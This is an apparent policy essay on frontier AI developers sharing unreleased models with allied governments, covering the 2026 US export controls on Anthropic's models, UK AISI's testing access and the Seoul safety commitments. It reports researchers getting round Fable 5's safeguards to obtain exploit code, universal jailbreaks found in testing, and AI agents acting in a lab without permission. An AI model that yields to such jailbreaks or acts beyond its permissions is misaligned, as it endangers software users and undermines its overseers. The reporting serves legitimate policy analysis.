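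When governments share the information with each other, a developer does not have to bypass its own government to inform an ally, although it loses some control over where its secrets end up. But this channel depends on both governments. If the US government is captured or inattentive, it will pass little to the UK, and that is when a second opinion from the UK would be most useful. A developer that values outside scrutiny should therefore also seek standing permission to deal with allied institutes directly.

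### Three designs for a coalition

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, that the US government would end up running the development of superintelligence as a national project. Winter and Bullock note that his plan includes a tighter alliance of democracies to pool resources and protect supply chains. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years over China, part of which the alliance could use to work on safety. The alliance would offer China a deal only when China could see that it was going to lose. Allies would contribute to the American effort, and a private developer would have little say in what those allies learned.

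Timing is the weak point of a plan to share after an American victory. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is right that winners have no reason to share, neither China nor the allies could rely on generous terms at that point. Katzke and Futerman add that a state that believes superintelligence will be decisive is unlikely to wait while a rival builds it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of sovereign democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would make their safety rules compatible and use AI to defend one another, including through drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Less like-minded countries could join once they met the standards, and Amodei hopes that eventually every country will. The essay does not settle whether allied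 governments could test a model before its release, though a coalition built on trust would be hard to run without such testing.

Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a pandemic started with AI's help would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to countries that the members do not trust, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. Ryan's template is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose inspections cover rivals as well as friends. This is a good argument for including more countries in writing and enforcing rules, but not for giving them access to unreleased models, because each new member adds to the risk of a leak. A small group could share test results while a much larger one negotiates the rules.

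In the third design, the coalition acts against the leaders in AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence, as if they had been attacked.

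On rough current figures, the EU and India together would pass both thresholds. The EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea together would pass only the output threshold, so America's rich allies could not start the treaty alone. The United States could also press members one at a time to leave. The treaty's designers accept that it must come early, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may tolerate any embargo.

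In Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's coalitions, allies use what they learn from a developer's briefings to help the United States stay ahead. Members of a middle-power treaty could instead use test results the developer shared as grounds for sanctions against it. A developer that wants a slowdown might accept that, but most would start sharing less.

### A worked example

Suppose an American developer has finished but not released a model that finds serious flaws in software. In testing, the model finds a way into a remote-access program that hospitals in Ohio and Leeds use, and no patch exists yet. The developer can take one of three routes, and its choice determines who learns of the flaw and when.

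| | Home government first | Allies at the same time | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| British testers and cyber agency | Up to 30 days later, unless Washington tells them sooner | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| The program's maker | When US agencies have confirmed the flaw | When either government or the developer reports it | Day 1, unless the developer warned it earlier |
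| Attackers | When the patch comes out, or after a leak | The same, with more people able to leak | Day 1 |

"Home government first" follows President Trump's June 2026 executive order. The order asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners get it, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. It also creates a clearinghouse to confirm flaws and distribute patches. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse with the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cyber agency, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

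If the clearinghouse works quickly and warns London, the hospital in Leeds loses very little. But the NSA also spies on foreign computers and might prefer to leave a useful flaw unrepaired. If downloadable models follow within four to seven months, a 30-day wait also uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the time British defenders have. The wait may last longer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, reported that officials had begun choosing which organisations get the newest models, although the White House denied that it approves releases.

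If the developer tells allies at the same time, the British cyber agency can warn hospitals on the first day, and British testers can use the model to test software that Americans rarely use. But more people then know about an unpatched flaw, and Britain's intelligence services have the same temptation to keep it secret for their own use. The developer can reduce the risk by sending the agency only the details of the flaw and giving the testers access through a monitored account, since neither needs the model's weights.

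Public release gives every country the same access, including those in no coalition, but attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Winter and Bullock observe that releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal but could have done serious harm.

The developer can handle access to the model separately from disclosure of the flaw. Stan reports that a senior official told Politico American testers should go first so that US systems are secure before partners get a new model. That is a reason to delay partners' access to the model, but a much weaker reason to delay telling them about a flaw in a program that both countries use. The developer could give US testers their 30 days with the model and immediately report the flaw to the program's maker and both countries' cyber agencies. If the US government objected to telling the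 British agency, the developer could still ask to notify the maker, which can send the same patch to users in both countries.

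## What has happened when allied governments sought access to frontier models?

Britain, through its testing institute, has had closer access to unreleased American models than any other ally, but the institute lost part of that access for several weeks in September 2026. The EU waited months to test one model. In June, every foreign user lost access to Anthropic's two best models overnight. Access depended mainly on what developers were willing to share until June, when it also began to depend on what the US government would allow.

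### Testing before release

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No British law entitles it to access a model or to a minimum amount of time for testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release. That summer, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release.

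The testers can get much more access than customers do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that British testers working on its safeguards against biological misuse had received versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests. They also had access to prototype safeguards and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. In return, they sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

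According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI, the US government, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. By contrast, UK AISI wrote in its 2025 trends report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

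The institute has also published results that developers might have preferred to keep quiet, even though it relied on them for access to their models. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, was the first to finish the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August it caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic doing things in the lab without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

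Developers were already concerned about American export law. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House asking it to loosen some export rules for safety testing. Such rules can hinder this testing because checking whether a model gives dangerous technical help may require showing that help to foreign testers. Eight months later the administration used export law to restrict access to models much more severely than before.

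### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It set up Project Glasswing, which gives the model to organisations that run or protect important software, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OraCore's *Anthropic's export ban shows AI sovereignty now matters* reports that Anthropic had given test access to 200 institutions in 15 countries by June, though OraCore is a minor technology site and the figure is hard to check.

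UK AISI had the model in April, while AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) estimates that the EU obtained access about two months after the first American organisations. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an agreement was reached in early June for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use the successor model, Mythos 5. The export controls then intervened, and ENISA did not begin testing until September, after what The Next Web calls months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

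ENISA began its tests about five months after Mythos Preview was unveiled. Downloadable models were four to seven months behind in hacking skill, so the EU spent most or all of its potential head start waiting.

European leaders were partly responsible for the delay, along with Anthropic and Washington. AI Frontiers argues that they could have negotiated guaranteed early access to such systems but were slow to do so. They also disagreed about whether they wanted the systems. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Britain's institute had a record of useful testing, which probably made it a more attractive partner for a developer than an agency that mainly wanted to use the model for defence.

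### The June 2026 export controls

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Amazon researchers then got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the administration. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort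 its customers by nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 listed US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| From 1 July | The listed US organisations, with other partners to follow | The general public |

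Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

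The administration blamed the company's behaviour. A senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model that officials knew was jailbroken, and that it was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). In July, Jacob Helberg, another official, defended the controls as a way to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

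Both sides describe a jailbreak, and neither disputes that Anthropic kept selling the model until the order arrived. They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the later evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them this ability. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had reason to want this result, but it also says that CAISI, a government body, tested the original safeguards and found them extremely strong.

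In the officials' defence, they had to decide before anyone had finished such tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the jailbreak had exposed those skills in a product on general sale, waiting two weeks to investigate could have allowed serious harm. But this argument supports a temporary halt for all users rather than a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak too. AI Frontiers calls it plausible that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export law because it was available. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) supports this reading, citing a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

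### Was access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department's letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, a licence rule that applies to a single company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with it.

The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted foreign nationals from every country, including Britain and Japan. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

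The other problem is whether anything was exported. The rule on foreigners inside the United States applies only if a company "releases" technology to them. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights or the source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The department could reply that users can distil a model from enough of its answers. But as the essay points out, programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and giving that program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

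Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. For a developer that wants to work with allied governments, the legal position depends on the type of access. Handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology, so the US government would have a strong legal basis for requiring a licence. It is much more doubtful that letting a British tester question a model that stays on American computers counts as an export. But a developer that relies on that doubt has to be willing to argue the point in court while its product is off the market.

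### What the ban did to allies

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that cyber defenders in allied countries lost access to the models along with everyone else. The economic damage was probably small. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5, remained available, and that most European businesses did not need the most capable Anthropic models. Cyber defence was the exception, because the strongest model may find a flaw that the others miss.

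British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and the White House refused. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), which reproduces a New York Post story, quotes an official who called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who put Britain's chances at zero, and adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. The official's remark makes some sense if the problem was a faulty safeguard, since a jailbreak works equally well in any country, but much less if the aim was to keep the model from adversaries.

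Other governments objected in public. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that a foreign government could switch off overnight, and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for broad access to American AI. Amodei, also at the summit, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports the three summit remarks.

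Threatening to stop depending on American AI is easier than doing it. Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75% for the United States, DW also reports. A more realistic response is to use several suppliers, some of them Chinese. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says the risk of a sudden cut-off gives open models a big advantage, since nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the ban also undercut the administration's policy of persuading other countries to adopt American AI.

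### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let the listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models.

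Anthropic made promises in return. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic's own list is longer. It promised US officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, technical staff to help test them, and a large allocation of compute. It also promised to show officials its threat reports before publishing them.

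These commitments do not mention foreign governments, although Anthropic said it hoped they might become a template for global coordination. Foreign partners also did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement was lifted. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, domestic and international. So in practice, a foreign partner still needed the US government's agreement to access the most capable models, even when the law no longer required a licence.

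The same informal control soon reached OpenAI. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, the July CNBC story, reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6 at release. OpenAI runs Daybreak, a group similar to Glasswing, for its cybersecurity model.

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. Anthropic did not explain the decision. British officials saw it as Anthropic falling in line with the Trump administration.

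The timing leaves some doubt about how much of this was Anthropic's own choice. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, so Washington either was not yet blocking all such tests or was treating the two companies differently. A White House request that both companies keep new models from the institute became public only on 25 September. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is possible if officials contacted the company weeks before the request became public, but Anthropic may also have acted without being asked, after its experience in June. By late September, it had twice declined to submit a model within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

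Observers disagreed about how serious this was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". McBride argued, according to The Next Web, that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought it was a loss for safety in general, because the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory, since an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

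A legal duty would give Britain a firmer claim on the developer, but it would not resolve a conflict with the US government. If American law forbade what British law required, the company would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Britain.

The White House dropped its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, reports that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times wrote that American developers could again share models early without getting into trouble with the administration.

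Around the same time, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security is not good enough to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. This weakens the case for keeping British testers out.

Just after Britain regained its access, Michael, who is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, defended the June controls and their future use. In an interview that The Information published on 19 October, he agreed that export controls are an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He compared them with earlier limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

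This justification differs from Helberg's. Controls that protect infrastructure should end when the model is safe. If the aim is instead to discipline a company, the government can lift the controls once the company gives in, whether or not the model is safe, and foreign hospitals and testing institutes can lose access over a dispute that doesn't involve them.

### Government partnerships are mostly something else

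Developers also sign agreements with foreign governments that have little to do with testing. In July 2025 OpenAI and the British government signed a voluntary, legally non-binding memorandum of understanding. Under it, OpenAI would explore investing in British data centres, and the two would look for uses of its models in areas such as justice, security and education. OpenAI and UK AISI would also share technical information more closely. Google DeepMind made a comparable agreement with Britain that December, under which it would give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and do more joint safety research with UK AISI.

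These documents cover both commercial and safety access, but the two kinds of access serve different purposes. A ministry that buys a chatbot gets the public product with its safeguards on, usually after release, and learns only whether it is useful. A testing institute needs the model earlier and with some safeguards off, and the developer earns no revenue from providing it. A developer can therefore announce a large partnership with an allied government without that government learning anything about the next model.

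Combining the two can also make a government less willing to criticise. A minister who hopes for a data centre has a reason not to embarrass the company that might build it. UK AISI has so far shown no sign of being silenced by this. A year after the memorandum, it reported its findings about unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents. But when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the government avoided direct criticism. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to its recent test of GPT-6 Astra.

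The June ban applied to both kinds of access, stopping a French company's subscription as well as a British tester's account. Starmer's request for an exemption covered all British nationals and companies, so granting it would have reopened the British commercial market as well as helping the country's defenders.

### How much can a developer do without Washington's consent?

For about two years, American developers gave British testers unreleased models without any public objection from Washington. This shows that a developer can follow the advice to inform allies when its home government is content or indifferent, but it is little evidence of what happens when the government objects. Since June 2026, no developer is publicly known to have given an ally a model against the White House's known wishes.

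Anthropic's experience helps explain why. It refused a request to withdraw a core product, and lost that product worldwide for nearly three weeks, shortly after filing to go public. A company is unlikely to take the same risk over a British safety test that earns it nothing. It might win in court because the government's legal case is weak, but a lawsuit can last longer than the few months in which a model is new, and the government has the other tools that Michael mentioned.

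Developers still have some freedom where the US government has not made its wishes clear. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra tested in London at about the time Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 suggests that developers can also share older models more easily than new ones, and general briefings are easier still. However, a three-month-old model is already much less useful as a warning.

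The British requests suggest that a narrow request is more likely to succeed than a broad one. Washington refused an exemption for a whole country in June but restored access for one testing institute in October. Two episodes are weak evidence, and the administration had calmed down by October. But Washington's first step in easing the June ban was also narrow: it listed organisations whose foreign staff could use Mythos 5. A similar list could include UK AISI or ENISA. A developer could ask the Commerce Department to agree in advance that any future order will exempt named allied institutes, so that a dispute between the company and Washington would not interrupt their tests.

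## What did companies promise at Seoul, and have they kept the promises?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies from six countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks it tests for, what levels of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model reaches them. They also promised to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Twenty companies have now signed, and twelve have published a framework. Most of the frameworks are too vague for an outsider to check, and four leading American developers have weakened or dropped the promise to stop.

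### The eight commitments

Britain and South Korea secured the commitments for the AI summit they hosted in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

Outcome 1 is that companies manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company will:

- I. assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
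- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without further safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are;
- III. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect the weights of unreleased models;
- IV. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
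- V. keep investing in its ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable for safety. It has one commitment:

- VI. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments.

Outcome 3 is that companies are open with outsiders, including governments. Each will:

- VII. tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and share more detail with "trusted actors";
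- VIII. explain how outsiders, if any, help to assess its models, its framework and whether it follows the framework.

The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Commitment IV is the most demanding, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. A company could set a threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. Two provisions make this a little harder: companies should give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text does not specify who should make that assessment, and it sets no penalty. A company's approach may also "evolve", as long as the company publishes its reasons.

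### Do allied governments count as trusted actors?

Under commitment VII, companies should share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". An American developer may count Britain or Japan as a trusted actor but does not have to. Even the commitment to share with the home government is weak, because the clause uses "should" where most of the others use "will".

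Commitment I, on testing, asks companies to consider results from independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". UK AISI could qualify as an independent evaluator, but as a foreign government body it seems to need the US government's approval. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from the institute, a developer could comply without breaking any promise it had made at Seoul. Commitment VIII comes closest to protecting the institute, because it asks companies to explain publicly how governments help to assess models. Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

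Britain helped to secure this text, but none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the two as one signatory. South Korea was better represented, since Naver and Samsung both signed.

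The companies' own policies on informing governments are similarly weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected them in its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that it has not dealt with, and Meta will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Either phrase could include an allied government. Anthropic has procedures for reporting serious incidents under Californian and EU law, so it reports to the EU because of that law rather than its Seoul commitments.

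### Who signed, and who has published a framework?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published safety policies. The table follows the December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025.

| Headquarters | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
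|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic\*, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia\*, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | None | None | 01.AI\*, MiniMax\*, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None | None |
| France | None | None | Mistral AI |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, so it concludes that eight of twenty companies broke the promise to publish.

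Of the original sixteen signatories, nine had a framework on METR's list in March 2025, a month after the deadline. xAI had only a draft, which it finished in August. IBM and Samsung had narrower documents, and the other four had nothing. Four more companies signed later and had little time. MLex (2025) reported their signatures on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened. Two of them, Nvidia and Magic, still had frameworks on the March list.

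The same six companies still had no published framework in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had none. So after the first few weeks, missing the deadline did not lead any of the late companies to publish.

Every signatory agreed to publish a framework. Some might say that this promise does not apply to them, because the commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, that excludes a Chinese model six months behind the frontier, and certainly any model from a company that has stopped competing there. But a company that signed as a frontier developer can hardly claim later that it is not one.

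Mistral may also have written a framework that the public has not seen. It signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its customers can build safety controls into its open-weight models to suit their own needs. But someone who wants to misuse a model will leave the controls out, so a public policy on severe risks would still be useful.

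### Do the frameworks contain thresholds that anyone can measure?

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a model reaches a certain ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must apply a particular safeguard. An outsider can check whether a company has kept such a commitment only if it defines both the ability and the safeguard specifically.

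Graders have mostly found that companies have not kept their Seoul promises. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original signatories just after the Paris deadline. It judged that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every component of the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

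SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, published a more detailed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a great deal by using existing practices.

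The companies did worst on the parts of a framework that make a threshold meaningful. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when writing about pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say.

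These scores measure how complete the companies' documents are compared with those of mature industries, not how safe the companies are. A careful company could score badly because it writes little down. But the Seoul commitments ask companies to write these things down, so low scores still count against the companies.

The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on their practices as well as their documents. The experts assessed evidence on 37 indicators and gave grades in six areas, including safety frameworks.

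| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

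Companies that signed but did not publish scored no better than companies that never signed. Z.ai got the same grades as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral got the same grades as DeepSeek. The grades are partly a matter of opinion, since each expert decided how to weigh the evidence. Axios notes that several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. However, Anthropic came first in both the SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute assessments, which used different methods.

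A numerical threshold is not enough by itself. xAI's framework has quantitative thresholds, but an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that it did not specify how breaching one would lead to new safeguards. Only Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, meaning the harm a model could cause, but the institute thought they were too high.

Even a detailed threshold can leave the company to decide whether it has been reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress went twice as fast as expected, plausibly because of automation. Both conditions are fairly precise, but the second depends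 on Anthropic's own estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

### Did the promise to halt survive?

Most of the big developers have rewritten their frameworks since Seoul. The table shows what happened to their promises to stop, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's account.

| Company | Earlier promise | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Dropped in February 2026 |
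| OpenAI | Deploy only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards (2023) | Deploy "High" models with safeguards; halt development of "Critical" ones until it has specified adequate safeguards; may loosen its rules if a rival does not apply comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or deployment on hold (2024) | "May" put it on hold (2025), then no such promise in versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
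| Meta | Stop development at its highest risk level; do not release at the next one down | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |
| xAI | Shut a system down until it has a more targeted response (2025) | No later wording reported; reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even the most dangerous models, those with "critical risk," if another company had already released similar ones.

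Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Karnofsky led the work on the new version. His 2022 playbook had called on companies to promise not to build dangerous systems.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while the others carried on, it says, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could force it to stop. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone.

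One of those recommendations is security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state from stealing model weights. Anthropic had committed to reaching this level under its old policy. Several playbooks treat such security as essential, and Karnofsky says an even higher level is not currently possible. Anthropic keeps its existing protections and promises to match a competitor's better ones if the cost is similar. It also publishes regular Risk Reports, which give its overall view of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

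Williams and Freund were at first unhappy about the change but came to accept much of it. They point out that the first version of the old promise already allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and that the second widened this exception to any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. But they also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports, and that reporting an unacceptable risk will alarm the public far less than actually pausing would.

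According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Some of this distrust is Anthropic's own fault, because it had let people believe that the pause was binding.

Commitment IV from Seoul has no exception for what competitors do. A company may change how it meets the outcomes, but stopping when a risk is intolerable is part of those outcomes. A signatory that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had done so would therefore break the commitment. The companies have given notice that they may not stop, but no signatory has admitted to such a release, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

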